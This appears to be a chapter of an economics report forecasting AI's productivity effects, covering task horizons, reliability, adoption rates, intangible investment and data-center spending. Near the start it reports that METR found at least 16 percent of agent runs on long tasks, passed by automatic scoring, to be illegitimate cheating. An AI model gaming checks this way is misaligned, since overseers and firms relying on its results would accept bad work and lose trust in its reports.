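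METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The previous version had the same weakness, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

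Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs its automatic scoring had passed on tasks of more than eight hours, and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. A company that relied on the same kind of automatic check would have accepted the bad work.

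### Success on companies' own work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI published results from its own research staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

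An average success rate like the 46 percent combines tasks on which AI saves very different amounts of time. If a three-hour task needs 15 minutes of instructions and 30 minutes of checking, the average net saving is 97 minutes at a success rate of 79 percent, 38 minutes at 46 percent, and nothing at 25 percent. A team that knows which kind of task it has can give the AI only those that save time.

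In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to estimate 80 percent horizons on real work. In Faisal's account, the estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of that gap may arise because the two figures measure different people's time. METR compares AI with skilled people who are new to the project, and a change that takes an experienced employee 15 minutes could take a newcomer half a day. But the gap still matters economically, because the company can save only the employee's 15 minutes.

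Judgment is another weakness. METR asked models to design AI tests that its researchers could use, and none produced a good enough test, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two strongest models available, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

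Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026 still needed a person to steer or contribute. The AI did not necessarily fail on these changes, since it can save time even when a person has to help. If a change that would take a programmer an hour needs only 10 minutes of their attention, the company saves most of the hour, but if it needs 50 minutes, the company saves very little. Because most changes still need a person, people's time limits how many changes the company can make. The software company that He and colleagues studied ran into the same limit when each of its reviewers had twice as many changes to check.

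### The O-ring argument

A failed task takes time to redo, and a poor result can also spoil the work around it. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production in which the quality of every task multiplies the quality of the others. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat, where a few mistakes can spoil the whole result.

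*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

Suppose a consultant's report has four parts, each done to a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. If the report's value is the product of these qualities, it is worth 0.8^4, or 41 percent of a perfect report. Now suppose AI writes one part, also at 0.8, and the consultant uses the time saved to raise the other three to 0.9. The value rises to 58 percent (0.8 × 0.9^3), even though the AI is no better than the consultant was. Using AI in this way improves the report as long as the quality of the AI's part is above 0.56. If that part has a quality of only 0.5, the report can't be worth more than half of a perfect one, even if the other three parts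 are perfect.

The argument therefore doesn't imply that AI is useless until it is perfect. It implies that the value of automating one task depends on what happens to the others. Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm may have to automate several tasks together before any of it pays, so adoption can come in jumps even if models improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise when AI does part of a job, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure measures, which simply add up tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on each other. (Jones and Tonetti study similar weak links across a whole economy.)

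The argument matters more for a bridge design, which one wrong number can ruin, than for a newsletter, where a weak paragraph does little harm to the others. Multiplying the qualities of the parts also assumes that nobody inspects them before putting them together.

### Reorganizing the work and letting machines check it

Companies can respond by changing how they divide the work, instead of adding AI to the existing process. They can give AI the tasks whose results are easy to test, keep irreversible decisions for people, and break long jobs into pieces that someone can check separately.

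Automating a group of related tasks may bring little benefit until nearly all of them are automated. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, considers tasks that each teach a worker something useful for the next. A lawyer who has to argue a case in court may still read the documents, even if AI can summarize them, because reading them is how she learns the case. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, but automating the rest adds more because the worker no longer has a reason to do any of them by hand.

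AI can also do some of the checking. If 5 percent of results are wrong and an AI checker catches 90 percent of those, only 0.5 percent get through, and a second checker that catches 90 percent of the remaining errors would reduce this to 0.05 percent. But if every model misses the same half of the errors, at least 2.5 percent get through no matter how many checkers are added. Models trained on similar data probably miss some of the same errors, so 0.05 percent is an optimistic estimate.

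EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that the business scholar Ethan Mollick used AI critics, fact-checkers and judges in projects with Claude Fable 5.2. These AI checkers found errors and proposed corrections, but Mollick had to judge for himself whether the work was too long, repetitive or unappealing. One user's account is weak evidence, though it fits METR's results on judgment. Machine checking should lower r most where a correct answer is easy to define, and much less where quality depends on taste or context.

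Even partial checking by machine is valuable. In the one-hour example, cutting the person's check from 10 minutes to 2 raises the time saved at q = 0.7 from 27 minutes to 35, provided the shorter check catches as many errors.

### Where forecasts put reliability

None of the three forecasts worked through earlier has a separate term for reliability. Each includes it, at least in part, in other inputs.

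Acemoglu's cost saving comes from experiments that measured finished work, so it already reflects the time people spent correcting the AI. Aghion and Bunel's saving does too, but they apply it to many tasks on which nobody has tested how often AI succeeds. Acemoglu's exposure figure also depends on reliability, because Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to count a task only if quality would not fall. His reduction for tasks with no objective measure of success comes closest to an explicit adjustment for reliability.

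Korinek and colleagues start from field trials, whose results reflect the checking that AI's work needs today. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI fully automates three quarters of the work it is used for. This assumes much of that work will no longer need close supervision, but the model has no input for how reliable AI must be before firms let it work that way. Readers who doubt the assumption can lower the automation share or the adoption share.

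The estimate by Tamkin and McCrory needs the largest correction, because it leaves out later checking and failed work. Their log gain of 1.6 means a one-hour task takes 12 minutes. If checking adds 10 minutes and 30 percent of tasks have to be redone, taking another hour each, the average rises to 40 minutes. The log gain then falls to 0.40, a quarter of the original. A gain measured in a field trial already includes checking time, so applying the same correction there would count it twice.

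The cost of errors that nobody catches is harder to find in these inputs. Most experiments end when the worker hands in the result, before a client has relied on it. He and colleagues found that the share of code changes later reversed held steady, but this is limited evidence because reversals include only the problems somebody noticed. For work in which a single mistake is expensive, a forecaster should estimate m × C separately, or leave the work out of exposure until such an estimate exists.

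## How fast firms and workers adopt language models

The adoption share, the fraction of exposed work that people do with AI, accounts for a third of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. No survey measures the adoption share directly. Published adoption figures usually count the firms or workers who use AI at all, which gives much larger numbers.

Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees and 40 of them use a language model. Each uses it for two of their five main tasks, and for only a quarter of the times they do those tasks. The firm counts as an adopter, and 40 percent of its workers use AI. But AI helps with only 4 percent of task instances (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.25), where an instance is doing a task once, such as preparing one tax return. If all tasks take equally long, workers also spend about 4 percent of their hours using AI, or a little less if AI speeds up the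 work.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a surge caused by the change in the question.

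Use has grown steadily since that change. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the result of each wave, from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. After an executive order, the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new term seems to have made little difference.

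Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's averages for the six surveys up to early October, 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers, though many of those workers may not have used it themselves. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude in a November 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

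Other sources give far higher numbers. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) uses business spending to estimate adoption at 46.6 percent in January. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which also uses Ramp's data, reports that more than half were paying for AI by September. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software, and its customers are not a random sample of American firms. Spending data also don't measure how often people use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

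A 2026 Federal Reserve staff note compares three surveys from around the end of 2025. According to TechInformed, the surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The note attributes the differences partly to how the questions were worded and how much use counted as adoption. Managers may also not know how their employees use AI, and some respondents may exaggerate their use because AI is fashionable.

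### Workers and hours

The most detailed worker data come from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe its methods and results. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31.0 percent in late 2024 to 45.2 percent in spring 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, as reported in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

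The August 2026 results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* are lower, at 40.5 percent of workers and 5.3 percent of hours. One survey is weak evidence of a decline, and the share of workers also fell by two points in late 2024 before rising again, but a fall of almost five points is large for a sample of about 3,500 workers. Estimates of how many workers use AI also differ between surveys. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partners which found that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly, whereas the quarterly survey found that 39 percent had used it in the past week.

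People who use AI at work spend about 13 percent of their working hours with it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. Bick and colleagues find that this share has barely changed since late 2024. Growth in total hours of AI use has therefore come almost entirely from new users, and it will slow as fewer workers are left to adopt AI, unless existing users use it more.

### The share of work done with AI

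Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for 10 percent of exposed task instances in mid-2026. They based this judgment on the Census figures, including a finding that workers used generative AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms. They chose a lower number because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks, and only some of the time.

Korinek and colleagues' figure of 1.4 percent (10 percent of an exposure of 14 percent) can be checked against the worker survey, which implies that AI helped with about 7 percent of all work. For every 100 hours worked in August 2026, people spent 5.3 hours using AI and reported that it saved them 2.1 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 102.1 hours, including 7.4 hours for the work AI helped with.

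This fivefold difference is partly because the 14 percent is a low estimate of exposure. The survey may also overstate use, because respondents choose from broad ranges of time and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest hours their answers allow. But Bick and colleagues criticize measures based on chat records, such as the one behind the 14 percent. Software that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's job, so it assigns too many conversations to generic tasks. It labels more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task in the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers.

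If AI helps with 7 percent of all work and 40 percent of work is exposed to it, the adoption share is about 18 percent of exposed work. A reasonable starting value is therefore between 10 and 20 percent.

| What the figure counts | Latest estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | early November 2026 |
| Workers employed by firms that use AI | 32% | late 2025 |
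| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Exposed task instances done with AI | 10–20% | mid-2026 |
| All task instances done with AI | 1.4–7% | mid-2026 |

### Where the 23 and 40 percent assumptions come from

Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a 2024 computer vision study in which Maja Svanberg and coauthors compared the cost of building and running software that interprets images with the wages it would save. In one of their examples, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system would cost. Across the economy, automation would have paid for itself on tasks that account for 23 percent of the wages paid for visual work.

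The result depends heavily on the fixed cost of a custom system, which a small business cannot spread over enough work. Many uses of language models have almost no fixed cost. The same bakery can use a chatbot to write job advertisements or answer suppliers for the price of a monthly subscription. The study applies better to agents that must connect to a company's own records and software, because somebody has to build and maintain those connections.

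The OECD economists assumed 23 percent adoption in their low case and 40 percent in their high case. The low figure matches both the spread of electricity over ten years and the figure from the computer vision study, and the high figure matches the spread of computers and the internet. They acknowledged that 40 percent might be too low because AI is easy to use. They also warned that AI companies might be charging artificially low prices to win customers.

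These historical comparisons track the share of firms that adopted a technology, but the OECD calculation applies those percentages to exposed tasks. According to the Census Bureau, the share of American firms using AI passed 23 percent in August 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. The share of exposed work done with AI was probably still below 23 percent.

### How much falling prices matter

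Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Aghion and Bunel based their adoption share of 50 percent on costs falling 22 percent a year, and at that rate a 13-fold drop would take ten years. If adoption of language models responded to falling costs in the same way, the share would have more than doubled within about a year. Use has grown much more slowly than that, which suggests that the price of AI is not the main obstacle for most users.

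The reason is that a worker's time often costs more than the model. The one-hour task from the previous section needs 15 minutes of instructions and checking, which costs $15 if the worker's time is worth $1 a minute. If the model costs $1 per task, a 13-fold price cut lowers the total from $16 to $15.08. If an agent uses $100 of computing instead, the same cut lowers the total from $115 to about $23, compared with $60 for doing the task by hand. (Both examples leave out failed attempts.) Falling prices therefore matter most for long tasks that agents carry out with little supervision.

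Companies don't necessarily spend less on language models as prices fall. Epoch AI's estimate tracks the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, but customers often switch to stronger models or use models for more work. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, spending per developer on one AI tool rose twentyfold in nine months.

### What slows adoption

Bick and colleagues compared actual use in each occupation with what the 2023 exposure ratings predict. The ratings account for about half of the variation in use between occupations. Some of the largest errors appear below.

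| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |

Receptionists, medical secretaries and tellers handle confidential data and follow set procedures, and they may gain little themselves from working faster. Executives and security analysts have more freedom to choose their tools. These differences fit the view that restricted data and company rules hold back adoption, but the survey did not ask people why they don't use AI. The ratings could also be wrong about these jobs, as Wan and colleagues found they were for restaurant hosts.

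The evidence on regulation and liability is similarly indirect. Only 5 percent of workers who prescribe medical treatments or devices use AI for it, compared with a prediction of 26 percent. Among workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance, 8 percent use AI for it, compared with a prediction of 28 percent. Yet half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI for that, compared with a prediction of 28 percent, although legal mistakes can be expensive too. Liability may matter less when a professional can review the result before anybody acts on it, as a lawyer can by checking a citation.

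The evidence is stronger for skills and habits, because people who do the same task differ so much in whether they use AI. Two fifths of tasks have adoption rates above 20 percent, but none exceeds 70 percent. The task explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether people use AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 percent, while allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44 percent. That tendency could reflect skill, curiosity or an employer's policy.

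Workers seem to use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Among current users, those who already used AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Enthusiasts may have started sooner, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks are ones for which people commonly use AI. They estimate that a worker becomes 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to use AI for a given task when the share of their other tasks done with AI rises by 10 points. This assumes that people keen on AI don't choose jobs with more tasks for which AI is commonly used. If the estimate is right, workers will use AI more as they gain experience, even if models don't improve.

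People can also use language models on computers and phones they already own, an advantage earlier technologies lacked. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. But this comparison counts anyone who uses the technology for work, however little. Opening a chatbot on an existing computer is easy, but a hospital still has to give an agent permission to use its records, and a firm still has to [reorganize](#) around the agent.

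### Projecting adoption with an S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The usual formula for this S-shaped path is

adoption share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches 50 percent and k sets the speed. On this curve, the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it grows by the same percentage every year.

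The ratio of adopters to non-adopters is 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 2 to 3 at 40 percent, which is six times as high. If adoption rises from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 40 percent at the start of 2030, the ratio grows sixfold in three and a half years, so k = ln(6)/3.5 = 0.51. At 80 percent adoption the ratio is 4 to 1, or 36 times its starting value, and reaching it takes ln(36)/0.51 = 7 years from mid-2026. The table repeats the calculation for all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

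| Scenario | Share at start of 2030 | Growth of the ratio per year | Reaches 23% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 26% | late 2030 | about 2042 |
| Middle | 40% | 67% | mid-2028 | mid-2033 |
| Extreme | 60% | 110% | late 2027 | spring 2031 |

Scenarios that differ by 20 percentage points in 2030 thus reach 80 percent adoption more than eight years apart. The starting value matters less. If adoption was already 20 percent in mid-2026 and grew at the middle scenario's rate, it would reach 80 percent in late 2031 instead of mid-2033. All these dates assume that people eventually use AI for every exposed task instance. If law or preference reserved a quarter of exposed work for people working without AI, adoption would never reach 80 percent.

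Recent data support different scenarios depending on the measure. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it grew 66 percent a year, almost exactly the rate in the middle scenario. Hours of use suggest slower growth. The share of all work done with AI grows 35 percent a year in the modest scenario and 85 percent in the middle one, because exposure rises along with adoption. The measured share of work hours spent with AI grew about 33 percent a year from late 2024 to spring 2026, or 16 percent a year if the series ends with the weaker August result. Hours are closer to what matters for a productivity forecast, but they exclude work that agents do unattended. If an agent does a day's work and takes up ten minutes of a worker's time, it adds only ten minutes to the total.

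Firms' plans help forecast AI adoption in the short term. EIG, a US think tank, notes that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months began to climb in August 2024, and that actual use began growing faster about six months later. In late 2025 and early 2026, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and 21.8 percent were using it in late July. The expected share ranged from 20 to 23 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use had reached 25 percent by November, so the plans were, if anything, slightly low.

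For a forecast that ends in late 2036, reasonable values for the adoption share are 25 percent (low), 50 percent (middle) and 80 percent (high). With the middle values from earlier, an exposure of 40 percent and a log gain of 0.40, these give TFP gains of 2.4, 4.9 and 8.0 percent. The low value is close to Acemoglu's and requires adoption to grow more slowly than even in the modest scenario. That could happen if models keep gaining the ability to do new tasks faster than people start using them for those tasks. The middle value is slightly below the modest scenario's level for late 2036. People would then do 20 percent of all work with AI, which requires growth of about 14 percent a year from the 5.3 percent of hours in August 2026, or 29 percent a year from Korinek and colleagues' 1.4 percent.

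## Complementary investment and delayed gains

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle small claims from start to finish. Its staff first have to make policies and past claims searchable for the agent, including those that exist only as scans. Programmers connect the agent to the claims and payment systems and limit what it can do there. Managers decide which claims a person must approve. Adjusters learn to check the agent's decisions and take over the difficult cases. The insurer also needs computing capacity, which it will probably rent from a cloud company.

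Apart from the computers, most of this is intangible capital, meaning lasting non-physical assets such as redesigned processes, training and organized data. Firms that already have some of it seem to adopt AI sooner. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US factories, 22.8 percent of which used any AI in 2021. Factories that used AI were more likely to have cloud computing, predictive analytics and structured management of production, but no more likely to have older computer systems on site. This is only a correlation, and well-run factories may simply adopt everything earlier.

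Most of the experiments behind forecasts of time saved leave out the cost of this preparation. Suppose language models save work worth 4.9 percent of output, the middle estimate from the previous section, but firms spend 2 percent of output a year on building and maintaining what the models need. Measured output then rises by only about 2.9 percent.

### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians count a new machine as economic output, but they treat most training and reorganization as ordinary running costs. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how this distorts measured productivity when a general-purpose technology arrives.

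Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $20 million of output a year. For two years, 10 of them reorganize its work around AI. Sales fall to $18 million a year with the same number of people on the payroll, so measured productivity drops 10 percent. The company is still producing $20 million a year, but $2 million of that is a new asset that nobody counts. When the ten return to their old jobs, the asset helps the company produce $20.6 million a year, and measured productivity is 3 percent higher than at the start. The extra $600,000 is a 15 percent annual return on an uncounted investment of $4 million, but it is recorded in the statistics as the result of better methods.

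For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth is

(services of intangible capital ÷ output) × growth of that capital − (uncounted investment ÷ output) × growth of that investment.

The services of the capital are what firms would pay to rent it for a year. Suppose these services and the uncounted investment are each worth 2 percent of output. Early on, investment grows 20 percent a year and the capital stock 5 percent, so the error is

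0.02 × 5 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.3 percentage points a year.

Later, investment growth slows to 3 percent, but investment is by then so high that the stock grows 12 percent a year:

0.02 × 12 − 0.02 × 3 = +0.18 points.

Measured growth is therefore too low at first and about 0.2 percentage points too high later, so the error plotted over time is roughly J-shaped. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even if firms still invest heavily.

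An error of 0.3 points is large compared with most forecasts. A TFP gain of 4.9 percent over ten years averages 0.48 points a year, so an error of this size would hide more than half of the annual gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how much intangible capital firms have. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be capital that accountants missed. Each dollar of research and development capital was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the statistical method. An earlier study they cite found as much as $11.80 for each dollar of computers, with a standard error of about $4. These ratios overstate intangible capital if investors were also paying for monopoly profits or were too optimistic, as they were about technology companies in the late 1990s.

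In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting the intangible capital that accompanies computer hardware and software would put US TFP 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The revised working paper gives a gap of 11.3 percent for the end of 2004. The gap was still widening by about 0.3 points a year, decades after companies began buying computers. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that AI will bring a rebound in measured productivity within ten years, because the rebound starts only when firms slow the growth of their uncounted investment.

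### What happened to factories that adopted AI

Actual factories seem to have lost real output as well as sales, unlike the company in the example, which lost only sales. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with performance records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower TFP than otherwise similar factories.

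A second method, meant to separate the effect of AI from the characteristics of the factories that adopt it, gives a loss of about 44 percent. That estimate covers only factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills. McElheran and colleagues warn against applying it to digitally advanced companies, and it would be unsuitable for a national forecast.

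Factories using AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories had the largest losses, about half of which came from abandoning management practices that had made them more productive. A forecaster who treated the whole dip in productivity as a measurement error would count output that was never produced.

Early adopters that survived grew faster on average in later years. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years in which manufacturing employment fell 1.5 percent. There are also signs that AI helped non-adopting factories in the same firm. If so, the losses at adopting factories overstate the firm's loss.

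These results support the idea of a dip followed by growth, but they provide little evidence of how long the dip lasts, because the researchers did not know the year in which each factory adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. Counting only survivors also overstates the later gains for adopters as a whole. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI, and some required changes to physical production. Giving office workers a chatbot should cause much less disruption, though handing a whole process to agents could cause about as much, since it changes who does what.

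### Data-center spending

Physical investment is easier to track. The table shows how much four companies planned to spend in 2026, in billions of dollars, as compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
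| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

The October total equals about 2.4 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI. Amazon and Alphabet say they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total could reach $1 trillion.

Long-term commitments are larger still. Bloomberg counts more than $3 trillion for these four companies and Oracle, as reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of this, $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026). Meta has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-center leases that have not started and can run for 30 years. The totals include some items unrelated to AI, such as Meta's consumer hardware and Alphabet's and Amazon's rights to films and other content.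 Because the companies have signed contracts, much of the spending would continue for years even if AI turned out to be less useful than they hoped. High spending in 2028 would be weak evidence that AI was paying off.

Much of this equipment also wears out quickly. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If the other three companies split their spending the same way, the four will buy about $475 billion of such equipment in 2026, and it will lose $79 billion of its value every year. GDP includes the full purchase without subtracting this depreciation.

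The companies have less spare cash to pay for further expansion. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Building data centers depends on the supply of components and electricity as well as money. Carollo and colleagues find that demand for some data-center components has exceeded production. Prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen and, together with more expensive software, have raised overall US inflation. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A finished data center also cannot operate until it has power, and the long-term commitments include energy contracts.

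When suppliers cannot keep up with demand, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices. The four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If prices had risen 20 percent over that year, the companies would have received only 53 percent more equipment, and the rest of the increase would have gone to chip makers through higher prices.

Better software can make up for some of the chip shortage by letting each server do more AI work. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, and Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

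### The elasticity of capital supply

The elasticity of capital supply is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. In their middle scenario, that price is 4.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. The table adds the extreme scenario and an elasticity of 6 to the 2030 results given earlier. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI, where the return on capital after depreciation is 6.5 percent.

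| Elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Return on capital | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

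Wages vary more than GDP because workers and owners of capital divide a TFP gain that hardly depends on the elasticity:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price ≈ TFP gain.

With unlimited capital, the rental price of capital stays the same and workers receive the whole gain. In the middle scenario, a TFP gain of about 3 percent then raises wages by more than 5 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the rental price rises 9.3 percent. Owners of capital then receive an extra 3.7 percent of output (0.4 × 9.3), which is more than the entire TFP gain, so wages fall.

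Workers do worst when capital is scarce and AI replaces many people while saving little on each task. In one variant of the middle scenario, the elasticity is 1, 90 percent of AI use is automation, no new tasks appear, and displaced workers take longer to find jobs. GDP still rises 7.2 percent, but workers' total income falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP.

The choice of 3 looks generous for a forecast that ends in 2030. Korinek and colleagues took half of a published long-run value of about 6, and they note that much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. The amount of extra capital their result implies is another reason for doubt. The model's capital stock is about 3.5 times GDP, so if GDP would be $33 trillion in 2030 without AI, a stock 13.8 percent larger means roughly $16 trillion of extra capital.

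If the four technology companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in each of the next three years, their investment will total $3.7 trillion worldwide, before subtracting worn-out servers. Other companies are also investing, and official statistics count a faster chip as more capital even if it costs the same, but these would have to make up a very large difference. If the US capital stock grew by only $3.7 trillion, or about 3 percent, the GDP gain would be about 4 percent instead of 8.3 percent under the growth accounting used earlier. That corresponds to an elasticity well below 1, at which the average wage falls.

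The model also treats all capital alike. With a return of 6.5 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, $100 of capital has to earn $11.50 a year. If the capital is servers that last six years, it has to earn about $23, and because servers wear out faster, the same investment sustains a smaller stock. A forecast for 2036 can reasonably use a higher elasticity than one for 2030, because companies have longer to build chip factories and power plants.

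### What would count against a J-curve

A believer in the J-curve can take high productivity growth as evidence that AI is working, but can also explain low growth by saying that the gains are still on their way. Messer, the founder of an AI company, gives the second explanation in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026), and expects the gains to take five to eight years to appear in productivity data, compared with fifteen for computers. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. These dates make the claim testable, though a forecaster should also state the size of the expected gain in advance.

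A J-curve can also account for only a limited amount of unmeasured growth. For official figures to understate growth by one percentage point a year in a $31 trillion economy, uncounted investment would have to rise by at least $310 billion every year. If a year of one person's work costs $155,000, another two million people would have to move into training, reorganization and similar work each year, and surveys of firms would very likely show a shift that large.

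Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar calculation for 2017 and found that $107 billion of uncounted investment, 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded corporate investment in AI, could account for a growth slowdown of 0.55 percentage points. But that amount would lower growth only in the year it first appeared. To keep growth down, uncounted investment would have to rise by about the same amount every year. They did not claim that AI explained the slowdown in earlier years, and the revised paper describes AI's effect as small but growing.

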